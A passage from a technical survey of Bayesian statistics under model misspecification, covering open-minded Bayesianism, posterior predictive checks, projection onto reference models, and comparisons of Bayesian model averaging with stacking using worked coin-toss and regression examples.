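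Leaving the true model off the list can lead to badly wrong predictions. Kriegler (2007), in *Updating and Testing Beliefs*, simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, but his list contained only models in which each value depends on the one before. In the worst case, after 5,000 observations, the posterior was tightly concentrated on a wrong parameter value, about 0.46. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 for the series, but the true figure is about 2.6. Under that model, values more than 5 away from zero would occur about once in 100,000 observations, but they actually occur about once in 19.

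His remedy is a version of Bayes's rule that allows for unknown models. The analyst might give probability 0.95 to the listed models and 0.05 to all others, without specifying how to divide the 0.05 among them. The rule then yields a range of posteriors instead of a single one. The highest possible posterior probability of the unlisted models grows rapidly if the listed ones fit much worse than some other model could. This growth indicates that something is missing from the list but doesn't identify it.

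### Adding a hypothesis after the data

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose open-minded Bayesianism for cases where the analyst thinks of a new hypothesis. The analyst splits the old catch-all hypothesis into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. The probabilities of the old hypotheses decrease, but the ratios between them do not change.

Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The inspector then wonders whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. She gives the three hypotheses equal priors, as if she had thought of the strips at the start.

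| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Posterior, two hypotheses | Posterior, three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000000001 |
| Kitchen does not | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Strips are contaminated | 1 | not yet listed | 0.9997 |

The bad kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the good one, but contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as the bad kitchen. The bad kitchen was nearly certain when there were only two hypotheses, and it is now very improbable given the same data. This result depends on the prior that the inspector assigns to contaminated strips after seeing the data. With a prior of 1%, their posterior probability is 0.984, and with a prior of one in 10,000 it is only 0.38.

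Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to handle the catch-all. The "vocal" version uses symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood, which appear in every posterior. The "silent" version drops the catch-all and states all probabilities on the condition that a listed hypothesis is true. When a new hypothesis is added, the silent version allows so much freedom in choosing its posterior that the old data may have no influence on it. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version ordinarily and the vocal version whenever a new hypothesis is added. With either version, the inspector learns only how probable it is that the strips are contaminated if one of the three hypotheses is true, not how probable it is overall. They accept this limitation in order to be able to add hypotheses.

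A worse problem is that people can invent hypotheses to fit data they have already seen. After the ten coin tosses, someone could propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. With equal priors for this and the two coin models, the new hypothesis gets a posterior of 0.998. If the next toss refutes it, someone can propose a similar one. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that the scheme of Wenmackers and Romeijn loses the guarantee that Bayesian forecasts will merge with those of the true hypothesis. They offer a "forward-looking" version that keeps a form of this guarantee. Hypotheses invented to fit the data would lose their advantage if new hypotheses got no credit for earlier data. But under that rule the inspector could not count the five dishes in favour of her new idea, and would have to try the strips on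 something she knows to be clean.

### Checking a model and expanding it

Nothing in this scheme leads the inspector to think of the strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that step outside the model, but they note that five positive results were very improbable under both of her original hypotheses. A posterior predictive check is a systematic way to look for this kind of surprise.

The analyst fits the model to the real data. The analyst then draws a parameter value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and calculates some feature of the simulated data, such as the average or the length of the longest run. Repeating these steps thousands of times, with a new parameter value each time, shows how the feature would vary if the model were true. The analyst can then check whether the feature's value in the real data is similar to the simulated values.

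Suppose the self-repeating coin gives 50 heads in 100 tosses and switches between heads and tails 20 times. Sequences simulated from the model of independent tosses also have about 50 heads, so an analyst who checked only the number of heads would keep the model. But the simulated sequences switch about 49 times, give or take 5, and fewer than one in a million switch as rarely as the real sequence.

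The simulation must copy the way the data came about, so the likelihood alone is not enough. In the earlier sequence of seven heads and three tails, the tenth toss was a head. The tosser may have planned ten tosses, or may have planned to stop at the seventh head. The likelihood and posterior are the same either way. But each simulated data set has ten tosses and a varying number of heads under the first plan, and seven heads and a varying number of tosses under the second. Gelman makes the same point about the data model and the likelihood in his blog post. He also distinguishes predictions by what the simulation holds fixed. He pictures a building full of rooms, each containing urns from which one draws data. A check could simulate new draws from the same urn, from another urn in the same room, or from an urn in another room.

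After a failed check, the analyst expands the model. For the coin, the natural expansion is to add a parameter for the probability that a toss repeats the previous result. Independent tosses are the special case where this probability is 1/2. With a uniform prior on this parameter, 79 repeats in 99 opportunities give a posterior mean of 0.79. The analyst then checks the expanded model on other features. None of these steps requires the probability that the old model was true. Mayo (2013), in *From Gelman's blog*, lists the published replies to Gelman and Shalizi, and the title of one includes the claim that these checks "can and should be Bayesian". Estimating the new parameter is certainly Bayesian, but choosing which feature to check and which parameter to add is harder to describe as an application of Bayes's rule.

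Critics object that a posterior predictive check is lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If a normal model with an unknown mean and a flat prior is checked on the sample mean, half of the simulated means lie above the observed one whatever the data, so the model cannot fail. The usual reply is that a check is meant to find out whether a fitted model can reproduce features that matter, not to reject true models at a fixed rate. A failure is serious because the model has already been fitted to the same data. Analysts can make the check less lenient by choosing features that the fitting does not automatically match, such as the changes of side, or by using new data.

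The reply is weaker for expansion, because an analyst who tries many additions and keeps those that fit may be fitting noise. Richard Artner, whose question prompted Gelman's blog post, recalls that Gelman once conceded that Bayesians are not immune to this. Gelman answers that the corrections would be minor in his own applied work, and that real research keeps bringing in new data and outside tests. He agrees that bad analyses are different, since a researcher looking for extrasensory perception could select results until the posterior probabilities were impressive. Gelman would rather fit all the data in one model that pulls the separate estimates towards zero than correct for the selection afterwards. The size of the corrections probably depends on how many alternatives the analyst has tried.

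### Judging simple models by a richer one

An M-complete analyst can avoid some of this searching by building one rich model, called a reference model, and using it to judge simpler ones. The reference model serves as the belief model.

One candidate is a Dirichlet process, a prior over all possible distributions of an observation. The analyst supplies a starting guess $F_0$ and a number $a_0$ that says how many observations the guess is worth. After $n$ observations with observed frequencies $\hat F$, the forecast is

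$$\frac{a_0F_0+n\hat F}{a_0+n}$$

If the guess is a fair coin and counts as two tosses, seven heads in ten tosses give a forecast of 8/12 for heads on the next toss, the same as Laplace's rule. Gutiérrez-Peña scores simple models by their expected log score under such a process. He uses the parametric models and their priors to build a predictor, and nobody has to believe them. If the guess gets no weight ($a_0=0$), the expected score is the model's average score on the data already seen, so models with enough parameters will look better than they are.

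Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, study a different use of a reference, called projection. The analyst fits the reference model to the data and takes a draw $\theta^*$ from its posterior. The next step is to find the parameter value of the simple model that brings its predictions closest to those of the reference:

$$\theta^{\perp}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tilde y\mid x_i,\theta^*,M_*)\,\|\,p(\tilde y\mid x_i,\theta,M)\big)$$

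Here $x_i$ are the explanatory variables for observation $i$, $M_*$ is the reference model and $M$ is the simple model. Repeating this for many draws gives a set of values that serves as the simple model's posterior. This procedure never fits the simple model directly to the data, and only the reference model needs a prior.

For example, suppose a reference model predicts an outcome as $2x_1+0.5x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Projecting it onto a model that uses only $x_1$ keeps the coefficient of 2 and raises the noise variance to 1.25, because the noise now includes the variation from $0.5x_2$. The loss in KL divergence is $\tfrac12\ln 1.25=0.11$. For a model with no variables, the loss is $\tfrac12\ln 5.25=0.83$. By this measure, the model with $x_1$ recovers 87% of what the reference can explain, short of the 90% threshold some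 statisticians have suggested.

Piironen and Vehtari compared ten methods of choosing variables in simulations with 100 candidate variables, of which 15 affected the outcome. They varied the sample size and the correlations, with 50 data sets for each combination, and scored the chosen models on 1,000 new observations. Their reference was an average over models with different sets of variables, and no method found a smaller model that predicted better. Searching for the variables with the best cross-validation score tended to overfit. Each score is nearly unbiased, but with 85 irrelevant variables some will improve the score by luck, and the search picks those. Projection was much less prone to overfitting. Piironen and Vehtari found the explained percentage an unreliable guide to how many variables to keep, because a simple model can differ from the reference and still be just as close to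 the truth. They recommend choosing the number by cross-validation, repeating the whole search with each part of the data held out in turn.

In these simulations, though, the data came from a linear equation with normal noise, and the models behind the reference had that form, so the problem was practically M-closed for the reference. The results show that projection simplifies a good reference well, but they give little evidence about what happens when the reference is bad. The researchers also tried real data, where nobody knows the true distribution, and made the same recommendation.

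A flexible model can still be a poor reference. A Dirichlet process covers every possible distribution of a single toss, but it treats the tosses as exchangeable. If it is the reference for the self-repeating coin, the simple model of independent tosses will seem almost perfect by comparison, because neither model accounts for the repetition.

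## Combining models: Bayesian averaging against stacking

An analyst who has several flawed models, and no reference model good enough to judge them by, can still combine their forecasts in a weighted average. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability, while stacking chooses the weights whose combined forecast best predicts held-out data. If none of the models is true, the two methods can give different results even with unlimited data.

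### Where BMA's weights come from

Suppose an analyst believes that one of the models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ generated the data $y$. The rules of probability then determine the forecast for the next observation $\tilde y$. It is the average of the models' forecasts, each weighted by the probability that its model is the true one:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y)=\sum_{k=1}^K p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)\,p(M_k\mid y),\qquad p(M_k\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_j p(y\mid M_j)\,p(M_j)}$$

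The second formula is Bayes's rule applied to models instead of parameter values. If the models have equal prior probabilities, their weights are proportional to their marginal likelihoods.

In the fair-coin example, the analyst lists only two models, one in which heads has probability 0.4 and one in which it has probability 0.6. The odds between them depend only on the lead of heads over tails, and a lead of 12 in either direction gives one model more than 99% of the weight. After 1,000 tosses, about 73% of data sets have a lead at least that large, although the two models are equally wrong. The BMA forecast is then close to 0.4 or 0.6, and its expected log score per toss is about 0.020 lower than that of the correct forecast, 1/2.

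Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA may face the same problem. They pair each candidate tree with a simplified model of how sequences change, and Bayesian analyses of long sequences often give implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. Ziheng Yang and Tianqi Zhu argued in 2018 that this may happen because the competing models are about equally wrong, in which case a large data set tends to give one of them a posterior probability near 1. If one model is slightly less wrong, the posterior eventually favors it, but with less data it can strongly favor a worse model. For example, if the coin's true bias is 0.51, the 0.6 model is better than the 0.4 model, but after 1,000 tosses BMA still gives the 0.4 model more than 99% of the weight in about 16% of data sets. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate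 for finding the best-approximating model and recommends leave-one-out cross-validation instead.

Exact ties between models are rare, but BMA also drifts to a single model when there is no tie. The model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence ends up with all the weight, even if a mixture would predict better. Similarly, the posterior within a wrong model usually concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter.

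### Vague priors

BMA's weights also depend on priors that barely affect the individual models' forecasts. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior of standard deviation 10. Widening the prior to 100 or 1,000 changes the estimate very little but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. As in the simulations by Fong and Holmes, the wider prior lowers the marginal likelihood by making the model's first few forecasts vaguer.

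Suppose 25 measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 have an average of 0.5. One model fixes the true mean at 0, and the other gives it a normal prior centred on 0. The table shows the results for three prior widths, with equal prior probabilities for the two models.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated mean in the flexible model | Weight of the flexible model | BMA's estimate of the mean |
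|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.80 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.31 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.04 | 0.022 |

An analyst might choose a prior standard deviation of 100 to express ignorance, which would move the combined estimate almost to zero. Someone who believed that the mean was as likely to be 80 as 0.5 would be right to accept this result. But people who choose a vague prior for convenience rarely believe that, and the fault then lies with the prior, not BMA.

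### Stacking step by step

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 as a way to combine point predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. The analyst first runs leave-one-out cross-validation on each model and records the probability it gives to each omitted observation, $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$. The analyst then chooses the weights that maximise the average log score of the mixture:

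$$\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

The last step refits the models to all the data and mixes their forecasts with these weights.

The ten tosses with seven heads make a small example, again with a fair-coin model and a model that gives the bias a uniform prior. The first gives every omitted toss a probability of 1/2, and the second gives an omitted head 7/11 and an omitted tail 3/11. If $w$ is the second model's weight, the average score is

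$$0.7\ln\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{3}{22}w\right)+0.3\ln\!\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{5}{22}w\right)$$

This peaks at $w=0.44$, where it is −0.681. The fair coin alone scores −0.693 and the unknown bias alone −0.706, so the mixture beats both, even though one of its components is worse than the other. (BMA also gives the fair coin a weight of 0.56 here, but that is a coincidence.)

The 0.4 and 0.6 models have no parameters to fit, so leaving a toss out does not change their forecasts. With weight $w$ on the 0.6 model, the mixture gives heads a probability of $0.4+0.2w$. Stacking scores best when this probability is as close as possible to the observed frequency of heads, $h$, so it sets $w=5h-2$, limited to the range 0 to 1. For a fair coin, $h$ approaches 1/2 as the number of tosses grows, so both weights approach 1/2 and the forecast approaches the correct value. If 491 of 1,000 tosses are heads,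 stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.455 and forecasts 0.491, whereas BMA forecasts 0.4001.

The table compares the two methods for a fair coin. The loss is how far a method's expected log score per toss falls below that of a forecast of 1/2, averaged over data sets.

| Tosses | Data sets in which BMA gives one model over 99% | Average loss, BMA | Average loss, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
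| 10 | none | 0.0050 | 0.0154 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.0130 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.0179 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.0196 | 0.00005 |

As the data grow, BMA's predictions get worse and stacking's get better. With only ten tosses, though, BMA predicts better, because six heads are enough for stacking to put all its weight on the 0.6 model, while BMA gives that model a weight of only 0.69.

Stacking does better in this example because it scores the mixture, while BMA scores each model separately and then turns the scores into weights. Cross-validation alone does not give this advantage. Pseudo-BMA, as Yao and colleagues call it, uses cross-validation but still scores each model separately. It keeps BMA's formula and replaces each marginal likelihood with the product of the model's leave-one-out probabilities. For the two coins, this product equals the marginal likelihood, so pseudo-BMA also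 ends up near 0.4 or 0.6.

A variant called pseudo-BMA+ accounts for the observed tosses being only a sample. It reweights the observations at random many times, computes the pseudo-BMA weights each time, and averages them. For 491 heads in 1,000, it gives the 0.4 model a weight of about 0.71, close to the 72% probability that 0.4 is the closer model, calculated earlier from a uniform prior over all biases. The method largely corrects BMA's overconfidence about which model is closest, but its forecast of 0.457 is still worse than stacking's 0.491.

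### A shortcut for the leave-one-out forecasts

With 3,000 observations and eight models, leaving out each observation in turn would take 24,000 fits. Yao and colleagues avoid most of this work by importance sampling. Removing $y_i$ from the data divides the posterior by $p(y_i\mid\theta)$, apart from a constant, so each parameter value drawn from the full posterior can stand in for a draw from the leave-one-out posterior if it gets the weight $1/p(y_i\mid\theta)$. The leave-one-out probability is then

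$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{1}{\mathrm{E}\left[\,1/p(y_i\mid\theta)\,\right]}$$

where the expectation is over the full posterior. For the coin with seven heads in ten and a uniform prior, the posterior average of $1/\theta$ is 11/7 and that of $1/(1-\theta)$ is 11/3. This gives 7/11 for an omitted head and 3/11 for an omitted tail, as before.

In practice, the average is computed over a few thousand draws, and a few of them can have enormous weights because the omitted observation would be very surprising under their parameter values. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with the values expected under that distribution. Its shape parameter measures how heavy the tail is. If this exceeds 0.7 for some observation, the approximation is unreliable, and the analyst should refit the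 model without that observation. For an omitted tail in the coin example, the shape parameter is theoretically 0.25, so the approximation is reliable. Yao and colleagues found the approximation poor when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

### Bayesian arguments for stacking

In 2013, Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen justified cross-validation, which some Bayesians distrust because it looks frequentist, as an approximation to a Bayesian decision. They treat the choice of weights as an action whose value is the expected score of the resulting mixture. Calculating the expected score requires a predictive distribution for the next observation, which the listed models cannot supply if they are all false, so Clyde and Iversen estimate the expected score by the average leave-one-out score.

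Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, prove that the approximation works in the limit. For a mixture $a_w$ with fixed weights $w$ and a score $u$,

$$\int u\big(\tilde y,a_w(y)\big)\,p(\tilde y\mid y)\,d\tilde y-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u\big(y_i,a_w(y_{-i})\big)\to 0$$

as the number of observations $n$ grows, with convergence in mean square. They prove versions for squared error, absolute error and the log score. The observations must be independent, and there are technical conditions, such as slightly more than four finite moments in the case of squared error.

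The proof compares the leave-one-out score and the posterior expected score with a third quantity, the average score of a mixture trained and tested on all the data. The difference between the posterior expected score and this average vanishes by an earlier result of Stephen Walker and Eduardo Gutiérrez-Peña. The difference between the leave-one-out score and this average vanishes because removing one observation changes a forecast less and less as the data accumulate. Weights that do well on held-out data should therefore also do well by the posterior expectation.

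Le and Clarke obtain the posterior $p(\tilde y\mid y)$ by averaging over the listed models, and their convergence theorem holds only for data drawn from that average. For the two coins, the data would have to come from a coin with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, so the theorem does not cover a fair coin. After 491 heads in 1,000 tosses, the best mixture under this posterior puts all its weight on the 0.4 model, while the leave-one-out score gives that model a weight of 0.545.

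An analyst with a separate belief model can make better use of Clyde and Iversen's argument. Suppose the analyst believes the coin has an unknown bias, with a uniform prior, but wants to report a mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 models. The belief model gives heads a probability of 492/1,002, or 0.491, on the next toss. Under that model, the expected score of any mixture is almost identical to its average leave-one-out score, so both give the same weights. The argument is therefore strongest in M-complete problems. For M-open problems in the strong sense, Le and Clarke say that stacking is not the Bayes action, because the convergence is undefined without a true law.

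### Simulations and data

Yao and colleagues first tested stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The candidate models were eight normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1, 2, ..., 8. BMA converges on the model with mean 3, whose expected log score per observation is 0.08 lower than that of the true distribution. Stacking mixes several models, and a mixture with weight 0.6 on the model with mean 3 and 0.4 on the model with mean 4 reduces this gap to about 0.011. Over 500 simulated data sets, stacking had a better average log score than BMA except with very small samples.

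They also added more and more copies of the model with mean 4. Each copy got its own prior probability, so BMA's forecasts shifted towards 4 and became worse. Stacking was essentially unaffected, because dividing the same total weight among identical models doesn't change its forecast.

A second test used regressions with 15 explanatory variables, all of which affected the outcome. Yao and colleagues varied the sample size from 5 to 200, simulated 100 data sets for each size, and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations. In the M-open version, each of the 15 models used only one variable. Stacking did best. BMA did better than choosing a single model, but lost this advantage with more data as its weight went to one model. In the M-closed version, the models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the largest model was the true one. With large samples, almost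 every method except BMA put its weight on the true model. Yao and colleagues attribute BMA's failure to the priors for the coefficients. BMA should eventually find the true model because it is among the candidates, but 200 observations were not enough.

Yao and colleagues also compared stacking with a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. They used three one-variable regressions and at most 50 observations. The mixture model took about 30 times as long to fit as stacking and predicted worse, probably because it was too complex for so little data.

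They also applied stacking to a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells might contain arsenic. The models predicted whether a household would switch to a safe well, given its distance from one, the arsenic level and other variables. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic, but a plain logistic regression got 0.09, even though it is a special case of the flexible model. The flexible model's probability of switching falls with distance when the safe well is close. Yao and colleagues consider this a flaw, and attribute it to the tendency of such curves to fluctuate at the edges of the data. Giving the plain model a small weight made the fall less steep.

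Earlier comparisons had more mixed results. In a 2003 comparison by Bertrand Clarke, BMA was never worse than stacking of point predictions when the true model was on the list and the noise was not too large. When the true model was off the list, stacking usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but BMA could still do better if the missing terms resembled those in the listed models. A 2013 study of M-complete problems with small samples, by Jennifer Clarke, Bertrand Clarke and Chi-Wai Yu, described a "bail out" effect, in which a predictor defaults to the simplest model on the list because the data source is too complex for it. Several kinds of predictor began to break down as the problems came closer to being M-open, so a good rule for the weights does not always ensure good predictions.

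### What a mixture cannot reach

Stacking finds the best mixture of the listed forecasts, which may still be a poor forecast. For a coin with a bias of 0.9, the best mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 models is the 0.6 model alone. In a comment printed with the paper by Yao and colleagues, Clyde makes the same point by moving the true mean in their first test from 3.4 to 42. With the mean at 42, stacking can do no better than BMA, which puts all its weight on the model with mean 8.

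Even when the truth lies between the models, a mixture may have the wrong shape. Mixing the normal distributions with means 3 and 4, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. Winkler and colleagues point out in another comment that averaging the quantiles instead of the probabilities would solve this example exactly, giving a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. Averaging quantiles would not suit data with two separate clusters, which only a mixture can reproduce.

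Requiring the weights to add up to one can also make point predictions worse. Le and Clarke take two regressions, each using one of two unrelated variables that both affect the outcome. If the weights must add up to one, each model gets 1/2 and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer. On data about the area burned by 517 forest fires, the best total weight was 0.91 with one way of constructing the models and 1.28 with another. When the models' probability distributions are mixed, however, the weights must add up to one so that the mixture's probabilities do too.

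The log score can be misleading when a forecast has another use. Grünwald and de Heide fitted polynomial regressions to 50 points, about half of which lay exactly at (0, 0) while the rest scattered around a flat line. The true average outcome was zero everywhere. BMA gave wildly curved estimates of it, and stacking made a milder version of the same error, while a tempered posterior stayed close to zero. Stacking took about 80 observations to catch up with the tempered posterior, and BMA took about 120. They explain that a complex model can get a good log score by averaging over many bad curves whose combined spread matches the scatter of the data. They kept only simulations in which the importance-sampling diagnostics looked good, which they acknowledge could bias the results. In their reply, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking with whatever score fits the purpose.

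### Gronau and Wagenmakers against leave-one-out cross-validation

Psychologists often want to know whether a simple law holds, such as whether a person guessing at random is right exactly half the time. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) argue in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that cross-validation answers such questions badly. One of their examples compares the law that every observation is a success with a model that gives the success rate a uniform prior. Suppose all $n$ observations are successes. The law gives each omitted observation a probability of 1, and the other model gives it $n/(n+1)$. The product of $n$ such factors approaches $1/e$, so the pseudo-BMA weight of the law approaches $e/(1+e)$, or 0.731, without exceeding it. The Bayes factor in favour of the law is $n+1$, which grows without limit.

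Under Jeffreys's prior, which favours extreme success rates, the law's weight falls towards its limit as successes accumulate. Gronau and Wagenmakers find it unacceptable that further evidence consistent with a law should reduce its support. The weight falls because the rival model, updated on the same successes, soon makes nearly the same forecasts. A scientist who wants to know whether the law is true has reason to object, but a forecaster has little reason to care how weight is divided between two nearly identical forecasts.

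Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that they never recommended these weights. Stacking gives the law a weight of exactly 1 for any number of successes and any of the priors, because the law predicts every omitted observation better than its rival. They concede that the lack of dependence on $n$ "may look suspicious", and explain that cross-validation assumes the current data represent future data.

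That assumption can lead to an infinite loss here. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has a 61% chance of landing heads on all of its first 50 tosses. Stacking then gives tails a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite when the first tail arrives. BMA gives tails a probability of 1 in 2,704, which is much too low, but its loss is a finite 7.9. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation is biased when the truth lies very close to such an extreme case. They also note that it needs far more data than a well-specified model does to detect small differences, and describe this as a consequence of "not trusting any model".

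In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) dispute the distinction between M-open and M-closed methods. They argue that a parameter value is a small model, so an objection to posterior probabilities for false models applies equally to posterior distributions for the parameters of a false model, which stacking uses. For example, they divide a coin's possible biases into three ranges (below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75) and treat each range as a model with a uniform prior. If the models' prior probabilities match the widths of the ranges, BMA gives exactly the same result as a single model with a uniform prior over all biases. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, the middle range gets 99% of the weight.

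Stacking's result depends on whether the analyst describes the ranges as one model or three. When the middle range is a separate model, it gives each omitted toss a probability of about 0.479, because leaving out a head shifts its estimate towards tails and leaving out a tail shifts it towards heads. The outer models shift much less, because the data keep their estimates near the edges of their ranges. An equal mixture of the two outer models gives each omitted toss about 0.498. Stacking therefore gives each outer model a weight of one half and the middle model nothing, although the data suggest a bias near 1/2. The forecast for the next toss is still 0.5, but the same weights would give a probability of about 0.65 that the next two tosses match, compared with 0.52 under the single model.

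The example shows that stacking's weights are not evidence about which model is true and may not suit a different forecasting task. It does not refute stacking as a way to predict one observation at a time, which is what the weights optimise. Gronau and Wagenmakers' argument that BMA is as legitimate as ordinary Bayesian estimation is also sound, but ordinary estimation goes wrong in the same way when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of the contaminated data, no single parameter value predicted as well as a mixture would have. Gronau and Wagenmakers' case is strongest for testing theories, and Vehtari and colleagues' for making predictions. For nested models, Vehtari and colleagues would usually drop the choice and use the larger model, if it passes its checks.

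### Weights that change

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every forecast, even when different models do better in different circumstances. For example, the 0.4 and 0.6 models could be applied to the coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.8. Half of all tosses are heads, so stacking gives the models equal weights and always forecasts 1/2, which loses 0.193 per toss. If the weights could depend on the previous toss, all the weight would go to the 0.6 model after a head and to the 0.4 model after a tail, and the loss would fall to 0.092.

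Yao, Vehtari, Gelman and Gregor Pirš developed this idea in 2021 as hierarchical stacking, in which the weights are functions of the explanatory variables. Separate weights for every circumstance would be unreliable where data are scarce, so a prior pulls the weights towards a common value. Varying the weights helps most when the models have different strengths, and only adds noise when one model is best everywhere.

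Time series need a different kind of held-out data, because predicting a left-out day's value from the days before and after uses information that a forecast wouldn't have. The economists John Geweke and Gianni Amisano instead have each model forecast every observation from the earlier ones alone, and choose the weights that maximise the mixture's total log score. In their reply to the comments, Yao and colleagues recommend this procedure when the aim is to predict the next value. They also suggest letting the weights vary over time, with a penalty on the size of each change.

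McAlinn and colleagues go further and question whether stacking is Bayesian at all. They propose Bayesian predictive synthesis, in which the analyst treats the models' forecasts as data and updates beliefs about how each forecast relates to the outcome. Unlike a set of mixture weights, this lets the analyst learn that one model's forecasts are usually too high, or that two models tend to make the same mistakes. But the analyst also has to specify a model of the forecasts' errors, which may itself be wrong. Yao and colleagues agree that this approach is more flexible, but find stacking easier to compute for complicated models.

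### When the future does not resemble the past

All these methods learn their weights from past performance. Vehtari and colleagues state the assumption behind the leave-one-out version, that future data come exchangeably from the same distribution as the observed data. An analyst who knows how future circumstances will differ can partly correct for this by reweighting the score. For example, a shop that expects more rainy days next year can give past rainy days more weight. This works only when the analyst can foresee the change and the data already include some examples of the expected conditions.

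Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.4 for its first 1,000 tosses and 0.6 from then on. By the change, typical data favor the 0.4 model by about $10^{35}$ to 1, and BMA takes about 1,000 more tosses to return to even odds. It then switches to the 0.6 model within a few dozen tosses. Stacking starts to adjust sooner, giving the 0.6 model a weight of about 0.2 after 250 new tosses and 0.5 after 1,000. But because it averages over the whole record, it would need 9,000 new tosses to reach 0.9. Neither method would have given any warning before the change, since the 0.4 model was predicting as well as any model could.

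Even if the law generating the data changed once, the data still follow a law, and an analyst who suspected the change could add it to the models. In an M-open problem in the strong sense, there is no distribution of future data for the leave-one-out score to estimate, so the score can still be computed but describes only past data. Clarke accordingly argues in his comment that stacking belongs to M-closed and M-complete problems, though people can still use it in others. He uses M-open in the strong sense, and his M-complete covers much of the weak sense. Yao and colleagues accept that it is unclear what happens to stacking in the limit if no mechanism generates the data. They write that assuming such a mechanism amounts to assuming that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time.

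BMA still has one guarantee in this situation. If two models start with equal weights, its total log loss on any sequence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, more than that of the better model. This guarantee is of little use if both models are bad. Dawid considers performance without any assumed source of the data the most incisive test of a forecasting method. In his comment, he wondered how well stacking would do on this test, and the reply from Yao and colleagues does not settle the question.

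## Changing the update: tempered, loss-based and robust posteriors

Stacking keeps Bayes's rule and changes only how an analyst combines the resulting forecasts. Other statisticians have changed the rule itself, partly because a wrong model's posterior is often too narrow or too wide, and partly because in some problems the posterior does not converge to the pseudo-true parameter, however much data arrive.

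### Lucky classifiers

Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem of this second kind in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (a longer journal version followed in 2007). A forecaster has to predict a yes-or-no label and has an infinite list of classifiers, each of which repeats its own clue as its answer. The construction allows the first classifier to err on 20% of examples and every other classifier on 35%. The worse classifiers make all their errors on hard examples, which are 70% of the total and where each does no better than its own coin toss. They are all correct on the other 30%.

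The forecaster's model wrongly assumes that the best classifier has the same error rate on every example. An example on which all the bad classifiers agree must be an easy one. The member of the model closest to the truth still pairs the first classifier with an error rate of 20%, and the prior gives it plenty of weight. For the other classifiers, the prior weight on the kth falls only a little faster than 1/k.

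After $m$ examples, a given bad classifier has been right on all the hard ones with probability about $2^{-0.7m}$, so the first $2^{0.7m}$ or so bad classifiers probably include one that has made no mistakes. This lucky classifier has prior probability about $2^{-0.7m}$ and likelihood close to one. The good classifier's prior probability stays fixed, but its mistakes reduce its likelihood to about $2^{-0.72m}$. The lucky classifier's posterior probability therefore exceeds the good one's by a factor that grows roughly like $2^{0.02m}$. The lucky classifier still errs on 35% of new examples, so another lucky one from further down the list then replaces it.

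Grünwald and Langford prove that this goes on forever, whether the forecaster uses the single most probable classifier or the whole posterior. The gap between the forecaster's error rate and the best classifier's can be as large as 0.16. The failure requires an infinite list of classifiers, since a finite one would run out of lucky ones. Kleijn and van der Vaart require that a model not be too complex in order to rule out lucky fits of this kind. The Bayesian's long-run error rate is also bounded, and cannot exceed about 29% if the best classifier errs 5% of the time.

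### Easy points in a regression

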